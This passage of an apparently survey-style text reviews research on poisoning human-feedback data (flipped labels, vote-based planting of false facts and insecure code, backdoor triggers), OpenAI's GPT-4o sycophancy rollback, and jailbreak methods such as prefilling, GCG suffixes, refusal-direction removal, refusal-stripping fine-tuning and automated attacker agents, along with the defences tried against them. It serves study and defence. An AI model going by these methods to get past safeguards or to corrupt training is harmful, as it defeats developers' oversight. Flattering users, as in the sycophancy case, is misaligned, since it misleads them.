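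The test case was a customer who wants to reduce hate speech. A classifier flagged hate speech in a quarter of 6,192 comparisons, and the platform reversed the labels on some or all of the flagged comparisons. Reversing all of them lowered the accuracy of a small reward model from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of a second one from 66.7% to 63.4%. Policies trained against the corrupted reward models shifted towards answers that a clean reward model scored lower, but the shift did not follow a consistent pattern across models.

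All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the judge was a reward model, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible more than how much damage it would likely do. A platform that runs the whole training process could do far more damage, for example by returning a different model. Reversing labels has the advantage that the software still appears to do its job.

### An ordinary user

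*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests three assumptions that have given companies reason to regard customers' votes as safe: a single user's votes are a tiny part of the total, preference training seems to change style more than knowledge, and users cannot write the model's answers. The attacker in the paper can only submit prompts and vote on the answers.

An upvote can reinforce only an answer that the model has given, and it has little effect if the model already gives that answer every time. The attacker therefore words the prompt so that the model gives a false answer about half the time and a true one otherwise, and then upvotes only the false one. Hillel and colleagues found that such prompts produced the false answer 43% of the time in GPT-5, 47% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 68% in Zephyr 7B.

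Hillel and colleagues then simulated the retraining, mainly on Zephyr 7B with KTO, which can learn from single votes. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. In the first test, the attacker tried to convince the model that an invented animal exists. They then asked the model, without the attacker's prompt, to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. When the attacker's prompts had also included the test question, the trained model chose the false statement 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so after the first attack the model no longer favored the true statement, and after the second it moderately preferred the false one.

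False financial news was easier to plant, perhaps because the model was already unsure. It chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and 81% after it. With 100 poisoned examples mixed into 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

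In the most worrying case, the attacker upvoted programs that connect to a web service without checking its identity, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the traffic. After training on 2,000 examples, including 200 of these, the model wrote code with this flaw in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to state a false fact in its own words. Hillel and colleagues found that the model went back to its original knowledge with datasets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false fact in 16% of its answers. They suggest that the model already writes insecure code at times, so votes only need to make it more frequent, whereas an invented fact has to replace what the model knows.

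Training with DPO instead also reduced the effect, to 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues describe this as comparable to KTO, but the figures are far below KTO's 51% and 65%. All of these models had about 7 billion parameters. A larger model might retain its knowledge better or learn the false claim from fewer votes, and the experiments do not show which.

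Users can poison human feedback through their prompts as well as their votes. Entezami and Naseh describe an earlier attack by Chen and colleagues in which the attacker is a regular user with black-box access. The user puts trigger words in ordinary prompts, and the triggers reach the reward model when the company turns the conversations into preference data.

### Whether the share or the number matters

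Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoned share of the data matters more than the number of poisoned examples, while Hillel and colleagues concluded the reverse. The difference is important for companies with a lot of data, because 5% of ten million votes is 500,000, far more than most attackers could cast, while a few hundred votes would take one person a few days.

The table gives both measures for some of the experiments.

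| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model only | 212 | 0.5% | Accuracy on triggered prompts falls to 44% |
| Rando and Tramèr, full RLHF | About 2,100 | 5% | Backdoor reaches the policy |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, trigger, chosen labels | 212 | 0.5% | Harmfulness of 3.42 out of 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, no trigger, chosen labels | About 10,600 | 25% | Same effect as 50% at random |
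| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit data | 3,500 | 1% | Praise in at least 95% of answers for four of six targets |
| Hillel and colleagues, false news | 100 | 1% | False headline chosen 73% of the time |

Most of these experiments cannot show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, because the researchers kept the dataset size fixed, so doubling the share also doubled the number. Rando and Tramèr based their conclusion on finding that a 3% attack with two passes of policy optimisation was weaker than a 5% attack with one. The policy encountered about 2,550 triggered prompts in the first case and 2,100 in the second, so the number of encounters was not decisive. But the reward model trained on 3% poison had also reversed its preferences less completely, and the comparison does not show what would happen with a larger dataset.

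Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. Nearly the same number of poisoned documents was enough to compromise the models in every case, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. Smaller fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern.

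The Bradley-Terry formula suggests an explanation for these results. Suppose an attacker has no trigger and wants the reward model to prefer harmful answers to a common kind of question. If 1,000 honest comparisons favour the safe answer and the attacker adds 100 that favour the harmful one, the best-fitting model still gives the safe answer a 91% chance of being preferred. The attacker needs more than 1,000 false comparisons to reverse the preference, and more than 10,000 if the developer collects ten times as much honest data. The outcome depends on the share of comparisons that are false, which is consistent with the 25% that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed without a trigger.

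A secret word or an invented animal never appears in the honest data, so the honest comparisons contain no evidence against the attacker's claim. Adding more honest comparisons therefore hardly weakens the attack, and the outcome depends on the number of poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. This explanation is also consistent with the lower bound that Yang and colleagues proved for reversed labels, which increases as the clean data more strongly oppose the attacker's target.

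A large dataset therefore protects a model's ordinary behaviour much better than its behaviour on rare subjects or unusual triggers. The evidence for this is strongest for training on text and for the direct methods. None of these studies tested both stages of standard RLHF on increasingly large datasets with a fixed number of poisoned comparisons. Hillel and colleagues also diluted their false news only a hundredfold, and a large provider's honest votes could outnumber an attacker's by far more than that.

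### The GPT-4o rollback

User votes do affect widely used models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had limited this sycophancy. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's first account of the episode as an example of a provider updating its models with user feedback.

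No attacker was involved. Many people honestly prefer an answer that agrees with them, and their votes pushed the model towards agreement. An attacker would have to move the model with a small minority of votes, whether other users' votes pushed the same way or the opposite way, so the episode is weak evidence about how many votes an attack would need. It does show that votes cast through a button in the product could change the behaviour of a deployed policy, and that the change got through OpenAI's checks before release.

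### Defences

The usual methods for finding and deleting poisoned examples come from image classification and have worked badly on human feedback. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoned comparisons mostly did not stand out in the model's internal representations or in their effects on its parameters. Removing the examples that were hardest for the model to fit also missed most of the poison. Removing the easiest 10% caught about 60% of the carefully chosen poisoned examples but failed against randomly chosen ones, so an attacker could evade this defence by choosing examples at random.

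Wang and colleagues tried the same kind of filter against RankPoison, deleting the 5% of examples that the model fitted worst. After filtering, the poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's on 65% of prompts, down from 73%. But its share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, compared with 7.4% for the clean model, so the filter probably removed useful safety data along with the poison. Honest annotators disagree often enough that a reversed label can look like an ordinary disagreement. Developers also cannot delete every harmful answer, because safety training needs examples of what to avoid.

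Training methods that tolerate accidental labeling errors do not necessarily resist attacks. Fu and colleagues compared five preference methods on Llama 2 7B. An attack lowered answer quality by an average of 28.6 points for rDPO, which was designed for noisy labels, and 30.0 points for ordinary DPO. IPO, which is less prone to overfitting, was the most resistant but still lost 22.7 points. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier work on robust offline RLHF addressed random noise and changes in the data, and develops a version of DPO for deliberately reversed labels.

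A stronger KL penalty also reduces the effect of poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning became more effective as λ fell and as training went on longer. Both findings are consistent with the formula for the optimal policy, which also implies that raising λ loses some of the benefit of honest feedback.

Using separate data for each stage looks more promising. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among answers from their poisoned policies. After supervised fine-tuning and the first round, the reward model rarely picked the poisoned answers, although the policy was writing them. It began to pick them only when most of the answers mentioned the target. They recommend training the reward model on data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data. Rando and Tramèr's attack also relies on data shared between stages,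 so fresh prompts for policy optimisation should weaken it by keeping the trigger out of that stage.

A provider can limit how much any one account contributes to the votes it collects from customers. OpenAI set a limit of this kind on the prompts for InstructGPT, though an attacker with many accounts could get around it. A provider could also discard votes on answers that only repeat text from the user's prompt. This filter would probably catch the published version of the attack by Hillel and colleagues, since their prompts supply the false answer, but it would also discard honest votes on tasks such as editing and translation.

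Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the large companies filter votes. Hillel and colleagues worked with open models and acknowledge that commercial systems may have proprietary safeguards they could not evaluate. They contacted major providers about the attack. An independent test would need a company to let researchers submit poisoned votes and then retrain a copy of its model on them with its usual filters in place.

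## Laboratory experiments on why safety training gives way

A developer can collect honest feedback, train a good reward model on it, and still release a policy that answers harmful requests when someone words them the right way. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues implies that such wordings exist for some models but does not explain why particular wordings work. Since 2023, researchers have looked for the reasons by altering the request, the first words of the reply, the network's internal activity or its weights, and checking when the model stops refusing.

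### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that an attacker can make these aims conflict, a cause of failure they called competing objectives. They tested this idea on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety testing.

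One attack told the model to begin its reply with an eager opening, which would make a refusal afterward read oddly. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests under this attack, compared with 3% without it. When the required opening was a neutral greeting, GPT-4 complied with 6%, so the wording of the opening mattered, not just the instruction to use one. Another attack banned phrases that refusals usually contain, and GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests. Reversing those rules to encourage apologies cut compliance to zero. Claude v1.3 complied with none of the requests under the eager-opening attack but 16% under the phrase ban.

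The other cause Wei and colleagues propose is mismatched generalisation, meaning that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 could read Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, but had probably seen few harmful requests in Base64 during safety training. When the researchers encoded harmful requests this way and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, because it usually could not understand the encoding.

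Both causes fit the formula for the optimal policy. A competing objective raises the starting model's odds of complying, and training can only reduce those odds by a fixed factor. Mismatched generalisation shrinks the gap between the reward scores for refusal and compliance, because the reward model's training data has no comparisons of answers to that kind of input. If λ is 1 and the starting model would comply half the time, a 5-point gap lowers compliance to about 0.7%, but a 0.5-point gap lowers it only to about 38%.

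Combining simple attacks worked best, and the strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. On 317 further requests that neither model would answer directly, trying the strongest attacks in turn worked for 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude v1.3. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, since it refused every role-play attack and even a harmless request in the same form. That training did not protect it from the other attacks. KataGo similarly remained vulnerable to some ring attacks after training on others.

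The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate, and they could not inspect how either company had trained its model. Their evidence for the two causes is therefore indirect, though the control tests make it stronger than a list of working jailbreaks would be. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a hypothesis and the reasons for failure poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisited mismatched generalisation by testing whether attacks that a model resists individually succeed when combined.

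### Safety training that mostly changes the opening

An eager opening may work so well because safety training has little effect on the rest of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took 330 harmful requests paired with prewritten harmful answers. At each token of each answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model and its pretrained version. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the KL divergence between the two was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

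The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a pretrained model begins its response to a harmful request with a willing opening half the time, and after such an opening completes the harmful answer 90% of the time. If training cuts the willing opening to 0.01% and changes nothing else, harmful answers become very rare, but an attacker who can force the opening still gets the harmful answer 90% of the time.

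Qi and colleagues explained why safety training might change mainly the opening of a reply. In RLHF, the reward model scores only answers that the policy writes. Once the policy opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it writes almost no half-finished harmful answers for the reward model to penalise. Similarly, people who write example answers for training don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. A refusal at the start is also enough to make a model look safe. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers started its replies with a stock refusal phrase.

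They then started the safety-trained model's replies with the first words of a harmful answer, an attack called prefilling. Prefilling five tokens made Llama 2 7B Chat produce harmful content for 42.1% of the requests, and 40 tokens raised that to 57.0%. Anyone can prefill a reply on an open model, and Anthropic offered the option for Claude at the time. Without prefilling, repeatedly sampling replies under different randomness settings still got harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests, because a few samples happened not to refuse.

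Restricting the format of a reply may have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer with a multiple-choice letter suppresses refusal. A single letter leaves no room for a refusal phrase.

### Searching for a suffix with the model's own gradients

An attacker who cannot write the opening can look for a prompt that makes the model write it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated that search. They added 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request and adjusted them to minimise

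L = −log P(willing opening, given the request and suffix)

The target opening restated the request so that the search could not succeed with text on a different subject. It left the rest of the answer unspecified, on the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to comply.

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^90 different 20-token suffixes. Testing every possible change to a single token would take 640,000 runs of the model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) narrows the choice by using the model's weights to compute the gradient of the loss L, which estimates how much each possible replacement at each position would lower L. GCG keeps the 256 most promising replacements for each position, runs the model on a random 512 of those 5,120 changes, adopts the best, and repeats the process 500 times. It has to run the model because swapping a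 token is a large change and the gradient is reliable only for small ones.

Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that would work on many requests by adding up the losses over 25 requests. On 100 other requests, the resulting suffix worked 98% of the time on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and 84% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) describes suffixes optimised on several open models at once and then tried on commercial models whose weights were private. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, 47.9% on Claude 1, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. A single suffix worked for 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 29.1% on GPT-4. Vicuna, one of the open models, had trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the attack transferred so well to GPT-3.5. Running the search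 for too long made the suffixes fit the open models more closely and transfer less well. These figures are from 2023 and do not predict how the attack would do against current models.

### A direction for refusal

Zou and colleagues' search finds suffixes but doesn't show what they do inside the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) partly explains this. A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. The researchers ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gives a direction in the space of activations. They did this at different layers and token positions, and for each model they chose the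 direction that controlled refusal best.

If r is that direction, scaled to length one, and x is an activation, the following operation removes the direction from x:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

In two dimensions, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10), the product x · r is 11. Subtracting 11r from x gives x′ = (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r. Removing this component at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

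Someone who holds the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them so that no layer ever writes along r. This requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers, and the researchers estimated that it would cost under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the edited models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but they consistently scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B complied 22.6% of the time with Meta's default safety instructions and 79.9% without them. The higher figure is the relevant one because the attacker controls those instructions.

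The refusal direction also helps explain how adversarial suffixes work. Arditi and colleagues attached a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat to 128 harmful instructions. It reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and the eight that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. The experiment tested one suffix on one small model, so other suffixes may work differently.

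Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a different direction for each. Removing one direction left other refusal components in place. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so one working direction is enough for an attacker. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises research that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while it answers.

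### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Fine-tuning can undo safety training in very few steps. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of its answers changed most, as they would if safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

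*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, showed that safety training can be undone without supplying examples of harmful answers. The study used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers commonly use to make models better behaved (Microsoft, 2026). For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, another model scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers had the scoring model, GPT-4.1, reward answers that were on topic, harmful and detailed. They kept a KL penalty so that the model stayed useful.

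The formula for the optimal policy predicts that such a reward raises compliance on the training prompts, but not how far the change spreads to other prompts. Russinovich and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a single prompt, a request for an alarming fake news article that involved no violence or explicit content. The model's rate of compliance with the requests in Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harm, rose from 13% to 93%.

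They repeated this on 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and scored each one by multiplying its attack success rate by the share of its ordinary performance that it kept. The average score was 79% after training on one prompt, 81% after training on many, and 69% for publicly released models with the refusal direction removed. The models tested were fairly small, and a high score does not mean that the answers would help someone do harm. The attack requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service that lets customers set the reward.

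The researchers ran two further tests to learn why one prompt was enough. After the training, Gemma 3 12B rated 93% of a sample of harmful requests as less harmful than before, and its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 on a scale of 0 to 9. The training may have changed how the model judges harm as well as whether it refuses, but it could also have altered the ratings without changing that judgment. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions linked to refusal had rotated by about 29 degrees on average, so they only partly overlapped with the original ones. Text models use the same mechanism to refuse requests on different subjects, so a single attack on it spreads widely. When the researchers trained an image generator on sexual prompts, the effect spread much less to violent and disturbing images, perhaps because the model had to learn to draw them.

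### Repairs inside the model

If safety training is shallow, developers can try to deepen it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which the reply begins with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep it helpful. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after this fine-tuning.

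| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, requests from the HEx-PHI test | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, requests from the AdvBench test | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repaired model was nearly as helpful as the original. In a comparison against an older OpenAI model, it won 49.5% of the time, while the original won 51.8%. The repair works best against prefilling, which resembles its training examples, and less well against suffixes. All of these attacks were designed before the repair. GCG normally optimizes only for a willing opening, but an attacker who knew about the repair could optimize for a longer stretch of harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the repaired model's safety.

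*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) deepened safety training by organising it in stages. Its method suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe replies about 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO, and the resulting models resisted prefilling better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm is clearest at the special tokens that mark the start of its reply. The signal reappears if a developer inserts those tokens again partway through a harmful reply, and it grows clearer the longer the reply has run. A developer could use this to make the model reassess what it is writing, without relying on how the reply began.

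Qi and colleagues also tried penalising large changes to the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens during fine-tuning. With this penalty, fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. Fine-tuning for harmless tasks still worked, although performance dropped slightly on some of them. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could use this method, but an attacker might respond with examples whose harmful part comes later in the answer. It cannot protect a downloaded model that someone trains with their own software.

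Two other repairs work on a model's activations. Circuit breakers train the model to redirect activations that lead towards harmful text to something unrelated, which spoils the answer partway through. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to behave well anyway. In principle, both should help when an attacker has already got past the opening of the answer. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. As with KataGo, low success rates for older attacks are therefore weak evidence that either method works. Both repairs also exist only in the weights, so further training can probably remove them.

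### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so it doesn't have to settle on refusal in its first few tokens. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains the model to use that chain of thought to reason about safety. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes the method in two stages. The model first learns from examples to recall a written safety policy and reason about it, and then trains by reinforcement learning with a judge that takes safety into account. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B this way, but this did not protect the model from an attacker who could retrain it. Before Microsoft's attack, it complied with almost none of the requests in four of the five safety tests. After training on the single prompt, it complied with more than 90% in three of those four and 46% in the other.

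Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning affects its decision. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they had four open models write five chains of thought, and then five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain of thought agreed much more than answers that shared only a prompt, so the reasoning helped determine the outcome.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused or complied. For one request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 continuations when the first sentence described someone asking the question. It almost always complied when a nearly identical sentence described the topic as something the model was trying to work out. Safety training in this model was still shallow, but the words that decided the outcome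 now came at the start of the reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed gradually. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison cannot show that deliberative alignment caused the difference.

Reasoning models also have a refusal direction, but studies differ on how much removing it increases compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed it from all four models and found that compliance rose less reliably than in ordinary chat models, while scores on reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), removing it from Qwen3-14B raised the attack success rate from 11% to 91%. The scoring may account for some of the difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which also grades how specific and convincing an answer is, so a model that stops refusing can still score low if its answers are of little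 use. In Microsoft's tests, a version of GPT-OSS-20B without the refusal direction succeeded on 98% of AdvBench requests but only 18% of those in StrongREJECT.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of a model's activations from that of its reasoning. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused and pushed the model's activations away from refusal under different conditions.

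| Activations | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Steered away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39–43% |
| Steered away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Steered away from refusal | Rewritten during steering | 94% |
| Not steered | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning evidently helped the model keep refusing, and reasoning written under steering produced much of the attack's effect by itself. In this model, refusal depends on both the activations and the text of the reasoning. An attacker with the weights can defeat both at once by editing the activations and letting the model reason afresh, so the added reasoning step is no obstacle to them. It also gives attackers without the weights a new target.

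Zhao and colleagues showed how such an attacker might use it by burying harmful requests in long puzzles, so that the model did a lot of harmless reasoning before it reached the request. In Qwen3-14B, the component along the refusal direction shrank as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. Attention also moved away from the harmful request, and disabling particular attention heads confirmed that they played a part. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of 100 HarmBench requests against each of four commercial models from 2025. It fits both of Wei and colleagues' causes, and the experiments do not distinguish between them. The instruction to solve the puzzle is harmless, so the model should follow it, and safety training probably included few requests that arrived after so much unrelated reasoning.

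The refusal signal can also vanish at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) traced it through the chains of thought of poorly aligned reasoning models. Many recognised harmful prompts and kept a strong signal while thinking, but lost it in the last few tokens before the answer. Retraining on the examples with the sharpest drop, 1.7% of the usual safety data, improved safety about as much as using all of it. Attackers who know about this repair may still find other weak points.

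More reasoning does not reliably make a model safer. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the open model s1-32B to reason for longer than normal, it complied with 80% of harmful requests, compared with 51% at its normal length and 27% when they cut the reasoning short. Their puzzle attack worked on GPT-5 mini 72% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting, 76% at low and 68% at high, which are small differences for a test of 50 requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra reasoning did make models harder to attack. The two findings are compatible if the benefit depends on what the model reasons about. Extra reasoning could strengthen refusal when the model considers whether a request is harmful, but weaken it when the model works on an attacker's puzzle.

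## Measured campaigns with AI attackers

In most laboratory studies of refusal, a researcher thinks of an attack and then tests it. A language model can do both jobs by writing a prompt, reading the target's reply and trying again, and it can work through thousands of harmful requests in days. When developers test their own systems by attacking them this way, they call it automated red-teaming.

### Attackers that write, revise and search

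In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one copy of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher play a chatbot while another wrote questions for it. A smaller classifier judged whether the replies were offensive. With no training for the task, the attacker wrote 500,000 questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, using the classifier for the reward and a KL penalty to keep the attacker near its starting point, so the objective had the same form as in RLHF. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept asking one kind of question that worked.

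The formula for the optimal policy explains this collapse. Suppose two kinds of question start out equally common and earn average rewards of 0.4 and 0.3. If λ is 0.02, ideal training makes the first kind exp(0.1/0.02) ≈ 148 times as common as the second, even though the second works nearly as well. The 2022 success rates don't apply to current models because the chatbot had no RLHF training, but the collapse is still a problem for attackers trained this way.

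Persuasion attacks need no search. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to evidence or expert opinion. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on at most 230 examples to rewrite a blunt harmful request using any of these techniques. Within ten tries, the rewritten prompts succeeded for more than 92% of requests on Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a 92% rate over ten tries would mean about 22% per try.

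An attacker can also learn from each refusal, as in Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the method described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023). The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. If it failed, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and verdict, notes what to improve and writes a new prompt. The target sees each prompt without the earlier ones, so its past refusals do not make it more cautious. PAIR used at most 90 queries per request, in up to three rounds of 30, whereas GCG used about 256,000. It succeeded on 88% of 100 requests with Vicuna 13B, 73% with Gemini Pro and 48% with GPT-4, but on only 4% with Llama 2 7B Chat and none with Claude 2.1.

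*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turns PAIR's loop into a tree search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). At each step, the attacker writes several variations of every surviving prompt. A second model discards the variations it judges unlikely to work, the target answers the rest, and the highest-scoring prompts survive to the next step. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR. With only one variation per step, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate changed much less, but the number of queries nearly doubled.

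PAIR and TAP start from scratch on each new request, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning stores what it learns in its weights and can reuse it on later requests. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) cites attackers of this kind with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models.

### Agents that rewrite their own attack program

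PAIR's attacker can change its wording but not its procedure, whereas the coding agent in *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) can change both. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, edits one file of code that generates attack prompts. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, runs that file against the target models for five minutes, has three model judges assess the replies, and returns a score with details of what worked. The success rate makes up 60% of the score, and variety, novelty and coverage make up the rest, which discourages the agent from repeating one trick. The agent forms a hypothesis about why the score changed, edits the code to test it, and keeps the edit only if the score rises.

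Gautam and colleagues ran the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds with three levels of freedom. In the later rounds, attacks succeeded 46% of the time when the agent could adjust only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite anything. In a separate run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the techniques the researchers had supplied succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. The agent then added two others, which produced 97% of that run's successes. One taught the target a random substitution cipher through examples, and the other put many harmless questions and answers before the request. The cipher is an example of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described in 2023.

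The two main runs cost $116 in model fees and took about 15 hours. Reusing successful prompts worked less well against stronger models. A set the agent developed on older models succeeded 40% of the time on average across five models not used to develop it, compared with 23% for the best existing set. It succeeded only 3% of the time on GPT-5.2, where a set developed on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini reached 8.5%.

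Other agents specialise in managing known attacks. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) describes one that can delete the turns in which a target refused and resume from an earlier point in the conversation. On 200 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the success rate of X-Teaming, an existing multi-turn attack, from 65% to 76%. It succeeded on 47 requests where the original version had failed, and 36 of those successes involved a deletion. This fits the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, in which each refusal left in the context counts as evidence for good behaviour.

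Dou and Yang then gave the target simulated tools. X-Teaming's success rate fell to 55.5%, and that of Crescendo, which escalates gradually, fell from 91% to 78%, while a third attack's rose from 51% to 56%. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the slow build-up that X-Teaming and Crescendo depend on. An attack's success rate in text-only chat is therefore a poor guide to how the same model behaves as an agent.

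### The Italian study of three Anthropic models

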